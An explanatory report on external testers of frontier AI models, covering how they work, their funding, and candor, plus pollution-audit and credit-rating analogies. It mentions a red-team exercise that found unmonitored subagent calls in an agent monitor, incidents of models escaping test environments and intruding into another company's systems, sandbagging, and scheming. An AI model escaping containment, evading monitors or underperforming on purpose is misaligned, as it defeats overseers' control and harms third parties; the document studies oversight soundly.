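# Commercial Red-Teaming Contractors and Mission-Driven Nonprofits as Testers of Frontier AI Models

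## What outside testers do, and what candor means in their work

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Before a company releases one, it tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether the model deceives its users, and how well its safeguards hold up. The results usually appear in a system card, which the developer publishes with the model. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but they also bring in outside organizations, called external testers, to test the model or review the company's own tests. Some are commercial contractors, businesses such as security firms and consultancies that the developer pays for the work. Others are mission-driven nonprofits, which have no owners, serve a public purpose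 and rely mainly on donations and grants.

A developer that evaluates its own model has a stake in the result, and outsiders can rarely check it because much of the evidence is confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares this with other industries, where independent auditors see the confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. In AI, the practice is young and still largely voluntary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites two rules that call for it. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

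### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes in unusual detail what a developer wants from outside testers. The company describes capability evaluation, methodology review and probing by subject experts, and treats red teaming as separate from all three.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. OpenAI lets the outside team use its own tests and draw its own conclusions about the capability. For example, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) devised a measure called the time horizon. METR gives a model tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Another example is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

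Red teamers try to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer learns where they are weak. Charnock and colleagues describe an exercise from March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on its systems with some autonomy). The exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was a bug that left calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

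In a methodology review, outside testers check the developer's own tests and reasoning. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it worried that somebody would retrain it for biological or cyber attacks, so it did this itself to estimate the worst case. Few organizations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its work instead. Over several weeks, it sent them details of the training method and records of the test runs. They sent back recommendations, some of which changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

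A reviewer in this position depends on what the developer hands over. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledges that methodology review cannot catch implementation errors that appear only when someone runs the tests. Still, much outside work may have to take this form. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that third parties should produce only a small share of the facts in a risk analysis, with the company reporting the rest. On that view, weighing evidence and generating it require different skills, and there is little reason for one organization to do both.

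Probing by subject experts is less structured. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, including harmful ones. The specialists worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI collected their answers through surveys and used them as one input to its assessment.

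What the developer asks for affects what a tester has to be frank about. A team that measures a capability by its own method reaches its own conclusion, which it can publish or defend, while an expert who fills in a survey may not reach one. The Frontier Model Forum also lists "supplementation", where the developer uses outside labor or specialist knowledge for its own assessment, and says this is less about judging safety claims. Testers who work on those terms may never form a view on whether the model is safe to release, so readers can infer very little from their silence on that point.

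### The course of an engagement

The developer decides whether to commission outside testing and picks the tester. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, provides for third-party evaluation if the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the framework 25% on third-party replication because OpenAI commits to having its results replicated only when its leadership asks for it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that can choose when to be reviewed may commission a review when it expects a favorable result and skip one when scrutiny would matter more.

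Next, the tester signs a contract. OpenAI's includes a non-disclosure agreement and sets out what testers may publish. OpenAI offers all of its testers compensation, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result. METR's early arrangements were less structured. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR describes its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal pilots, for which the companies gave it some non-public access and computing credits. METR wanted formal arrangements but did not yet have them.

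The tester then gets access to the unreleased model, typically over an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model. OpenAI provides early checkpoints (versions saved before release) and, where a test requires it, versions with fewer safeguards. It has also let some testers read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. That text can expose sandbagging, where a model recognizes a test and underperforms on purpose. The tester has to keep all this material confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organization.

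Testing an early checkpoint limits what a tester can conclude, because the model released to the public may differ. METR's team was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) when it tested GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a caveat that no one could reliably judge the risks of the model at launch until ARC had experimented on the final version and done its own fine-tuning (further training).

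The testing takes days or weeks. METR's exercise at Anthropic lasted three weeks. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI on an investigation planned for two. The investigation followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Testers normally send their findings to the developer first, in a private report. The developer can start fixing problems, correct factual errors and ask the tester to remove sensitive details. It then writes its own summary of the outside work for the system card. Sometimes the tester also publishes a separate report. METR and the security firm Irregular did so for GPT-5, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, did so for OpenAI's earlier o1. OpenAI reviewed each of these reports for confidentiality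 and accuracy before publication. When the tester doesn't publish a report, the public has only the developer's summary.

A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an external tester who works inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), and OpenAI made a similar commitment the same month. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

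### How much of the testing comes from outside

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), offers a preliminary count. The researchers matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal to the developers. The remaining 166 or so average a little over two per system card. The same few outside organizations recur across developers, and they rely on a small set of funders, in some cases including the developers whose models they help to evaluate.

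The count covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, as the researchers acknowledge. It misses tests that developers commission but never mention, and much of the work that no developer commissioned. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, and much of this work may never appear in a system card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers social effects such as bias and privacy, draws on 248 outside sources and 186 release reports from developers. A count of evaluations is also a poor measure of effort, since a quick benchmark run and a study of several weeks can each appear as one item. The 68% is therefore best read as a figure about what system cards show. It is probably still the best figure available for the testing that informs release decisions, most of which developers commission or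 run themselves.

### Candor

Candor here means how fully a tester reports what it found, including adverse results, the limits of the test and any disagreement with the developer. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a survey Anthropic had cited was weak evidence about the overall level of risk, given its sample size and the framing of its questions. In the investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood disclosed that they could not query the model involved and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. *Audit Cards* (2025) contains a template for such disclosures, with entries for who the auditor is, the scope and method of the evaluation, the auditor's access and resources, what protected the integrity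 of the process and who reviewed the work.

Candor is different from accuracy, competence and independence. An accurate report contains only true statements, but it can still leave out the worst result. Competence is the ability to find problems. A weak team, or a good one with two days and a restricted model, may report everything it saw and still have missed important problems. Independence is freedom from ties and controls that could bias the tester's judgment. It probably makes candor more likely, but a nonprofit that takes no money from the developer can still soften its findings to keep its access, and a contractor paid by the developer can report everything it found. Charnock and colleagues mention close relationships with a developer's staff and dependence on future work as reasons an evaluator might soften its findings.

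Candor also depends on the audience, since a tester may tell the developer, a regulator and the public very different amounts. The developer usually hears the most. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full audit report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for bodies that a government would designate to check AI systems. Developers get the full findings on their own systems, but a separate administrator who pays the verifiers gets none, since seeing them might threaten the administrator's impartiality.

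Reporting to regulators is for now less settled than reporting to other audiences. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators send a government body a largely unredacted report of especially serious or unresolved concerns, but they expect this to be hard to set up while developers take part voluntarily. They found no formal escalation process in METR's public account of its exercise at Anthropic, so it is unclear where METR could have turned if Anthropic had declined to fix the bugs.

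A tester can tell the public nothing, state only that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the evidence. The bare statement may mislead readers, who can take it as a sign that the developer passed the review. A tester can be entirely frank in private and silent in public. Suppose a contractor gives the developer's security team a list of forty ways past a safeguard, and the team fixes them all. The contractor has been fully candid with its client and the model is safer, but the public has learned nothing about how weak the safeguard was or how carefully the developer had built it.

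Testers are justified in withholding some information from the public. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes a tension between openness about test methods and the need to stop others from reproducing dangerous capabilities, and candor does not require a tester to publish a working attack. A candid tester can still mark what is missing and explain whether it matters to the conclusion. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews that it could not publish in full, and tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on them. Practice varies, even within one organization. Charnock and colleagues note that some supporting context was removed from a later METR report, which covered several developers, and that the published version does not mark every removal.

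Without such marks, a reader of a short, reassuring report cannot tell whether the tester found nothing, held something back, or wanted to publish more and could not. Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that public information about current assessments rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

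## What separates a contractor from a nonprofit, and the organizations that fit neither

Readers who cannot tell whether a tester withheld something may judge it by its type, and trust a nonprofit more than a company the developer pays. These labels are less informative than they seem because each combines four separate properties: legal form, source of income, stated purpose and freedom to publish. In the simplest case, a contractor has owners, earns its income from developers' fees, aims to make a profit and reports only to its client, while a nonprofit differs on every point. Few of the testers that developers use fully match either description.

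Legal form determines who can take an organization's profits and who can sell it. A company's shareholders can do both. Nobody owns a nonprofit, so it has to put any surplus back into its work. A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders, but its charter also binds it to a stated public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are PBCs themselves, so the form alone is weak evidence that a tester will put the public first.

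Funding for testers can come from developers, donors, governments or investors, and one tester may draw on all of them. According to Brundage and colleagues, organizations that assess AI generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. Investors' money also pays salaries, though it isn't income in the accounting sense, and investors expect a return.

Stating a public purpose is easy, and companies do it too. Irregular, a security firm, announced its venture funding in *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, which describes the firm's mission as protecting the world as AI systems grow more capable. A purpose probably constrains a tester only if somebody can enforce it, such as a director with a mandate to enforce it or a donor who can stop giving.

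A tester's freedom to publish depends less on its type of organization than on the contract for each test. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and testers almost always negotiate these contracts case by case and keep them confidential, and that the terms often limit what the tester may disclose. They also describe private evaluators as typically nonprofits, so these limits evidently apply to nonprofits too. Some testers may not be free to say that they did the work. Google DeepMind often refers to outside assessments of its models without naming the assessors, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether those assessors are allowed to discuss their work.

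Of the four properties, freedom to publish most directly affects what the public learns. The other three affect whether a tester would want to publish findings that are bad for the developer.

### What the commercial testers sell

Faculty, a British consultancy founded in 2014, tests frontier models as one of several lines of business. It also advises clients on AI strategy, sells decision-support software to companies, and builds custom AI systems, including the early warning system that the National Health Service used during the COVID-19 pandemic. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on the safety of frontier models, according to ITPro's *Accenture acquires Faculty, poaches CEO in bid to drive client AI adoption*.

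Faculty's *AI Safety & Governance*, a sales page aimed at companies that use AI, includes an endorsement from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He says OpenAI relies on trusted teams such as Faculty to "help us assert" that its models will meet its own safety standards. This may just be loose advertising language, but taken literally, it describes a supplier that helps its client make a claim, which is a different job from checking whether the claim is true.

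Faculty now belongs to Accenture, a consultancy with about 784,000 employees. Accenture (2026) announced the purchase on 6 January 2026 and completed it on 16 March without disclosing the terms. More than 400 Faculty staff moved to Accenture, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer. Accenture presented the deal mainly as a way to help its clients adopt AI, and it has its own business agreement with Anthropic. Warner said that Faculty would keep its focus on safety. Faculty has continued its testing so far. *Beyond manual red teaming* (2026), which Faculty published in June, describes the company's red teaming of frontier models for biosecurity and a system it built to automate such work.

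Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a specialist security firm whose known customers are AI developers and governments. It uses its own platform to simulate attacks by models on computer systems and attacks on the models themselves. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud and to recommend ways to prevent such misuse. OpenAI has cited Irregular's evaluations in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Irregular also develops defenses. It wrote a white paper with Anthropic on keeping data confidential while a model runs, and worked with the research organization RAND on how to prevent the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

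In September 2025, Irregular announced $80 million in funding, led by the venture firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and described its annual revenue as "millions". Even if revenue was $9 million, the funding was almost nine times that. The investors presumably expected sales to grow a great deal, and the most obvious buyers are the developers whose models Irregular tests.

A year later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported a new round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. As of 23 September 2026, the round was not final and Irregular had not commented, so the valuation is provisional. It would equal $30 million for each of the firm's 50 employees. Investors were apparently willing to pay this even though models from several developers had escaped Irregular's test environment that year. Co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the bad publicity had done no damage and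 that the firm had deepened its work with the leading labs. That work now includes helping train their models to be safer.

Security firms bring habits from penetration testing, in which experts attack a client's systems with permission. Brundage and colleagues write that the client gets a detailed report that ranks the weaknesses and recommends fixes, often over several rounds. They value keeping the findings private at first because this gives the client time to fix the weaknesses, but they want the findings to become public eventually so that other companies can learn from them.

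Crowdsourced platforms sell access to people who are not on their staff. HackerOne hosts bug bounties, in which a company rewards outside hackers for the flaws they report, and Gray Swan holds public contests to break the safeguards of AI models. Bounty programs pay nothing to participants who find no flaws and usually pay more for flaws with greater impact, so participants have little reason to play down a finding when they report it to the developer. The public benefits from this only if the program's rules let participants publish.

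Data-labeling firms such as Scale AI mainly sell developers examples that people have written or graded, for use in training models. The same workers can write hostile prompts and grade the answers, so red teaming is an easy service to add. Testing may then be a small part of what a client buys, alongside much more training data.

### Where the nonprofits get their money

Nonprofits differ on whether they take developers' money. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it also turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers. Most of its income comes from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and a small part comes from a contract to provide technical assistance to the European AI Office. It does accept free tokens from developers, the units in which they meter the use of their models, and describes the amount as significant. METR's work consists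 largely of running models on long tasks, so without this help it would have to buy many of these tokens or run fewer tests.

METR's stated mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. A contract that kept every finding private would defeat that mission, whereas a security firm could sign the same contract and still fulfill its purpose.

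SecureBio asks for-profit developers to cover the costs of some assessments and accepts no funding for others, and it discloses which was the case in each public report. It refuses any funding that depends on the results and lets no developer control its research. When SecureBio believes its access to a model was too limited to assess something relevant, it says so in the public report.

Developers pay SecureBio for more than the costs of individual assessments. In 2025 it licensed its evaluations to several frontier labs, which *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) calls a step toward "a more durable model". It also assessed models before release and had experts take its tests so that the models' scores could be compared with theirs. It gave developers training datasets, as well as lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of their training data. A company could sell all of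 these services, and supplying training data is the core business of a firm like Scale AI. Like Irregular, SecureBio may later have to test a model that it helped to make safer.

Philanthropy still pays for much of this. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) records a grant of $4 million, and the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since added a multi-year grant. Other money comes from government contracts in the United States and the EU, and from grants by what Mueller and Donoughe call the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the developers' Frontier Model Forum. They give no amounts, so it is unclear from their account whether SecureBio still depends mainly on donations. Because it is a nonprofit, SecureBio cannot distribute a surplus to shareholders or raise money by selling shares.

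Transluce is known for white-box evaluation, which examines a model's internals as well as its answers. In December 2025 it joined METR, SecureBio and five other organizations in founding the AI Evaluator Forum, where evaluators coordinate on shared standards. Faculty, Irregular and Apollo Research were not among the founders. If enough testers agreed on minimum terms for publication, developers would find it harder to pick whichever tester accepts the tightest restrictions, though the agreement would have less effect without the main commercial firms.

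### How Apollo Research became a company

Apollo Research moved from the nonprofit category to the contractor category in January 2026, which makes it a useful test of how much legal form matters. Since 2023 it had operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to projects without their own. It specializes in studying scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, it ran evaluations for all major labs in 2025.

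On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor and becoming a PBC. It had raised this possibility publicly when it launched and had also told the foundations that funded it. Brundage and colleagues, writing the same month, still counted Apollo among the nonprofits.

Apollo's main reason was scale. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it expected a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also thought safety research was far behind what the risks required, and that a company could more easily grow to the necessary size. In the longer term, it expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it.

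This argument is strongest for software, since investors will pay to develop a product that might later sell to thousands of customers, but donors seldom will. It is less convincing for evaluations. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff at the time and Apollo 15 to 20, so METR, which stayed a nonprofit, was probably larger. METR has since placed six people inside Anthropic without taking on investors.

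Apollo raised the money in a seed round, the first stage of outside investment. The venture firm 50Y led it, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said that its investors understand and support its mission, and that they had offered more than it took, but it did not give the amount.

The investment pays for a product team, which Apollo keeps separate from its research. The team started with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. Its product, Watcher, looks for dangerous behavior by these agents before it causes an incident. Apollo planned to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, then to a broader market. Philanthropy still funds Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

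The new company needed the rights to what the nonprofit had produced. Donors had funded that work for a public purpose, so giving it to a company with shareholders for free would have turned their gifts into private gain. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the PBC bought it from the nonprofit at that value. Apollo had not yet decided what to do with the nonprofit, but it wanted to spend the remaining funds on the original mission, such as the science of scheming. The announcement doesn't include the valuation firm's name or the price, so outsiders cannot judge from it whether the nonprofit got a fair deal.

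To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. On a board of three to six members, mission directors would hold between a fifth and a third of the votes, so the other directors could outvote them. Apollo mentioned no veto, though it said that it was working on further safeguards. A mission director can still object if the company plans to suppress a finding, and can resign if it goes ahead.

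The conversion gave Apollo owners who expect a return, and that return depends largely on selling software. The companies it wants as its first customers overlap with the developers whose models it evaluates, so after a harsh report Apollo could lose a software contract as well as the next evaluation. But it now also stands to gain when scheming looks common, because Watcher is worth more to a company that fears what its agents might do. Readers of its findings have to allow for both pressures. Keeping research and product apart should help, but Apollo did not say in its announcement who can overrule whom when they disagree.

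Apollo faced other pressures before it converted. As a nonprofit, it already needed developers to give it early access to their models. It cited "market demand" for its evaluations as a reason to convert, which suggests that some developers were already paying for them or were ready to. Apollo had also published rules for conflicts of interest two months before the change, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

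Apollo also continues to speak publicly as a company. Around the end of September 2026, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Apollo also published principles for embedded evaluators that call for publicly reported assessments. This is good evidence that it remains frank about the field as a whole, but weaker evidence that it is candid about any one customer, because a tester risks less by warning about the whole industry than by criticizing one client's model.

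### Other testers between the labels

SecureBio is a nonprofit with paying customers. Its opposite would be a company that publishes whatever it finds, and Irregular comes closest to that. According to Kovacs in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*, the company has published several papers on its research into Claude and ChatGPT. However, OpenAI reviewed Irregular's report on GPT-5 before publication, and the published papers don't show whether Irregular was free to publish one that a developer disliked.

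UK AISI fits neither label because it is a government body, with no owners or donors. Brundage and colleagues put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at over 100, more than their estimates for METR and Apollo combined. They also single it out for publishing a relatively large, though still limited, amount about its methods and findings. Because it is publicly funded, it doesn't depend on fees from developers, but it still needs them to give it access to models before release. UK AISI also helps fund another tester, METR, which lists it among its supporters.

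The table compares six testers on the four properties. "Not stated" means the figure is missing from the tester's own announcements and descriptions of its work. The last column shows what each tester is known to publish, because the contracts that determine what it may publish are rarely public.

| Tester | Legal form | Sources of money | Stated purpose | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
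| Faculty | Company owned by Accenture | Fees from companies and governments; developers' share not stated | Helping clients adopt AI safely | Descriptions of its methods; contract terms undisclosed |
| Irregular | Company with venture investors | Fees in the "millions", exact figure not stated; investment | Protecting the world as AI grows more capable | Research papers and some test reports; contract terms undisclosed |
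| Apollo Research | PBC with venture investors since January 2026 | Investment, philanthropy and product sales; amounts not stated | Reducing extreme risks from frontier AI | Research and some test reports; contract terms undisclosed |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Grants, payments and license fees from developers, government contracts; shares not stated | Reducing biological risks, including those from AI | Research and test reports that disclose any developer funding |
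| METR | Nonprofit | Donations and a small EU contract; free tokens but no cash from developers | Discovering and publishing evidence on AI capabilities and risks | Research and its own reports, some after a developer's review |
| UK AISI | Government body | Public funds | Assessing advanced AI for the British government | Some methods and findings; contract terms undisclosed |

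## Does being paid by the developer soften a tester's findings?

Several of the testers in the table earn fees from the companies whose models they test. A developer doesn't have to buy a false report for this to matter. A tester who hopes for more work from the same client has a reason not to displease it, even if nobody at either organization ever mentions this. The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer chooses the tester.
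2. The tester needs the developer to hire it again.
3. Unwelcome findings make the developer less likely to do so.
4. The tester's findings therefore drift toward what the developer wants.

Developers choose their testers today. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that they can shop around for a lenient one, and compares them with the banks that, before 2008, tried one rating agency after another until they got the grade they wanted. Even under Illinois' SB 315, developers will hire their own auditors. Still, shopping around is probably harder in AI than in most markets, because few organizations can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. That gives a good tester some bargaining power. But most outside testing is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes every available tester can often release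 a model without one.

A tester with other sources of income has less need to be hired again. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, warn that third parties who depend on continuous demand from AI companies may produce favorable assessments to stay on good terms with them. The warning applies more to Irregular than to Faculty, which has many clients besides AI developers. METR doesn't charge developers fees, but it could lose access to their models.

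There is little public evidence on whether developers drop testers over unwelcome findings, because contracts are confidential and a developer that stops hiring a tester doesn't have to explain why. Anthropic gave METR's staff office space even after METR had publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report, which suggests that criticism doesn't always end the relationship. But METR is a prominent nonprofit that does not depend on Anthropic's money. A small contractor can't count on the same treatment, and fear of losing the work could be enough to soften its findings, even if the developer wouldn't drop it.

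A developer may welcome evidence that its model has a risky capability, such as working alone on long programming tasks, because customers pay for it. The pressure on a tester to soften findings is probably greatest when a result would delay a release or force the developer to add expensive safeguards.

If being paid by the developer softens a tester's findings, it probably does so through judgment calls rather than invented results. Testers make many of these, such as how long to keep trying to get past a safeguard and whether a partial success counts. A tester could settle every doubtful case in the client's favor without writing anything false.

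### What a flat fee leaves in place

Under OpenAI's November 2025 policy, a tester's payment never depends on the result. The company offers every tester money or credits because it believes outside testing needs secure funding to last. When testers decline payment, OpenAI attributes this to their "organizational philosophy".

The rule against tying a tester's fee to its findings prevents obvious abuses, such as a bonus for clearing a model, but it doesn't cover the decision to hire the tester again. Suppose a hypothetical tester charges a flat $200,000 per model and hopes to test four more models for the same developer, for $800,000 in total. If a harsh report lowers the chance of getting that work by 20 percentage points, it costs the tester $160,000 in expected income, almost as much as the current fee. The more future work a tester expects from a client, the more it stands to lose by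 upsetting that client, even if its current fee is fixed.

OpenAI wants a group of qualified organizations that regularly evaluate its models, and it writes of "sustained relationships" with them. A tester who already knows a developer's systems can get more done in a short engagement, but the prospect of repeat work also gives the tester more to lose. Readers will struggle to find out how much, because the contract excerpts that OpenAI published with the policy make the agreement's terms confidential.

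### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

There is no known controlled study of paid AI testers, and one would be hard to run because there are few testers and no independent measure of how dangerous a model is. The closest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers could return to the same factory and measure its pollution again.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required annual audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the study chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. The auditor visited three times, took air and water samples, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying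 about 24,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half of them in the new system for 2009 and 2010. The rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system changed four things:

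- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors. The fee averaged 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

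The researchers also sent the engineers to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, to measure how honest those audits were. The auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than the engineers' to show pollution within the legal limit. The gap was larger for airborne particles, where auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit and the engineers reported 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

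The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate figures.

Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. This suggests that the terms of the work changed what auditors reported, and that the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. The auditors in Gujarat became much more impartial once they had a financial incentive to be. In earlier work that Duflo and colleagues mention, Max Bazerman and others had thought that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

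However, the experiment can't show how much of this came from ending payment by the client, because every plant in the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, with accuracy pay added in the second year. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would have worked alone. Central payment would achieve little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and repeat measurements would deter little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. They have some separate evidence that accuracy pay helped. When it began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, but its timing was not random, so something else may have contributed.

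The comparison with AI testing is closest on who hires and pays the tester, and weaker on measurement. Pollution has a legal limit, and a second team can check a reading within days, while an AI tester often has to decide what would count as dangerous as well as whether the model meets that standard. Other researchers can test a model after its release, but rarely with the same access, so their check is only partial. Gujarat's audit market was also in a bad state before the experiment, with regulators, auditors and plants all agreeing that its reports were unreliable. The 29-point figure therefore shouldn't be applied to AI, but two broader findings do carry over. Ordinary professionals gave different answers depending on who hired and paid them, and formal penalties for lying did little to stop them when nobody checked their work.

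### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA, the safest grade, down to C. Investors originally paid for these grades by subscription. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the agencies moved in 1970 to an issuer-pays model, in which whoever wants to sell a bond pays the agency to rate it.

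Before 2008, banks packaged home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. Most of the riskier loans ended up in these securities, most of which got an investment-grade rating, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest agencies, each rated more than 10,000 of them in 2006 and 2007. From July 2007, the agencies downgraded the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage-related securities to junk, the label for high-risk debt. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 8,000 securities.

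The Senate investigators found that analysts at both agencies had known about the worsening loans for years. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* explains that accurate ratings might have put investors off, slowing the supply of new securities and reducing the agencies' profits. The prospect of future deals was enough to discourage accurate ratings, even if no bank made its fee conditional on a AAA rating.

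The crisis doesn't prove that charging issuers caused the bad ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed the crash on the collapse of a housing bubble fed by low interest rates, easy credit and scant regulation, and such a crash would have hurt some honestly rated securities too. The 1970s provide a better test because Moody's started charging issuers while S&P was still charging investors, which it did until 1974. Researchers can therefore compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it. Once issuers paid, its ratings rose to match. They rose only for bonds where S&P could expect higher fees or where credit quality was lower, the cases where a conflict of interest should matter most.

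This isolates the effect of who pays better than the Gujarat experiment does, but its meaning is disputed. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default after they switched to charging issuers, compared with agencies that investors paid. Ratings could have become both higher and more informative if S&P had been too harsh before 1974, but it would then be a coincidence that it had been too harsh mainly on the bonds that now promised higher fees or carried more risk. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. On balance, dependence on the client probably raised ratings but didn't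 make them worthless.

*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that people who rate companies on behalf of investors lean toward whatever suits the investors' position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A tester paid by someone other than the developer may therefore have a different bias, and informed readers can limit the damage whoever pays.

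Of the two analogies, credit ratings are closer to a public statement that a model is safe, because the client wants to show both to other people. But a bank could hardly sell its securities without a rating, while an AI developer can usually release a model without an outside verdict. The pressure on AI testers should therefore be weaker for now, though it would grow if customers or governments insisted on a pass. Testers' mistakes may also take longer to surface. Defaults eventually exposed the bad ratings, but a model that was wrongly cleared might never cause visible harm, or might cause harm that nobody traces back to the test.

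### Reputation and other clients

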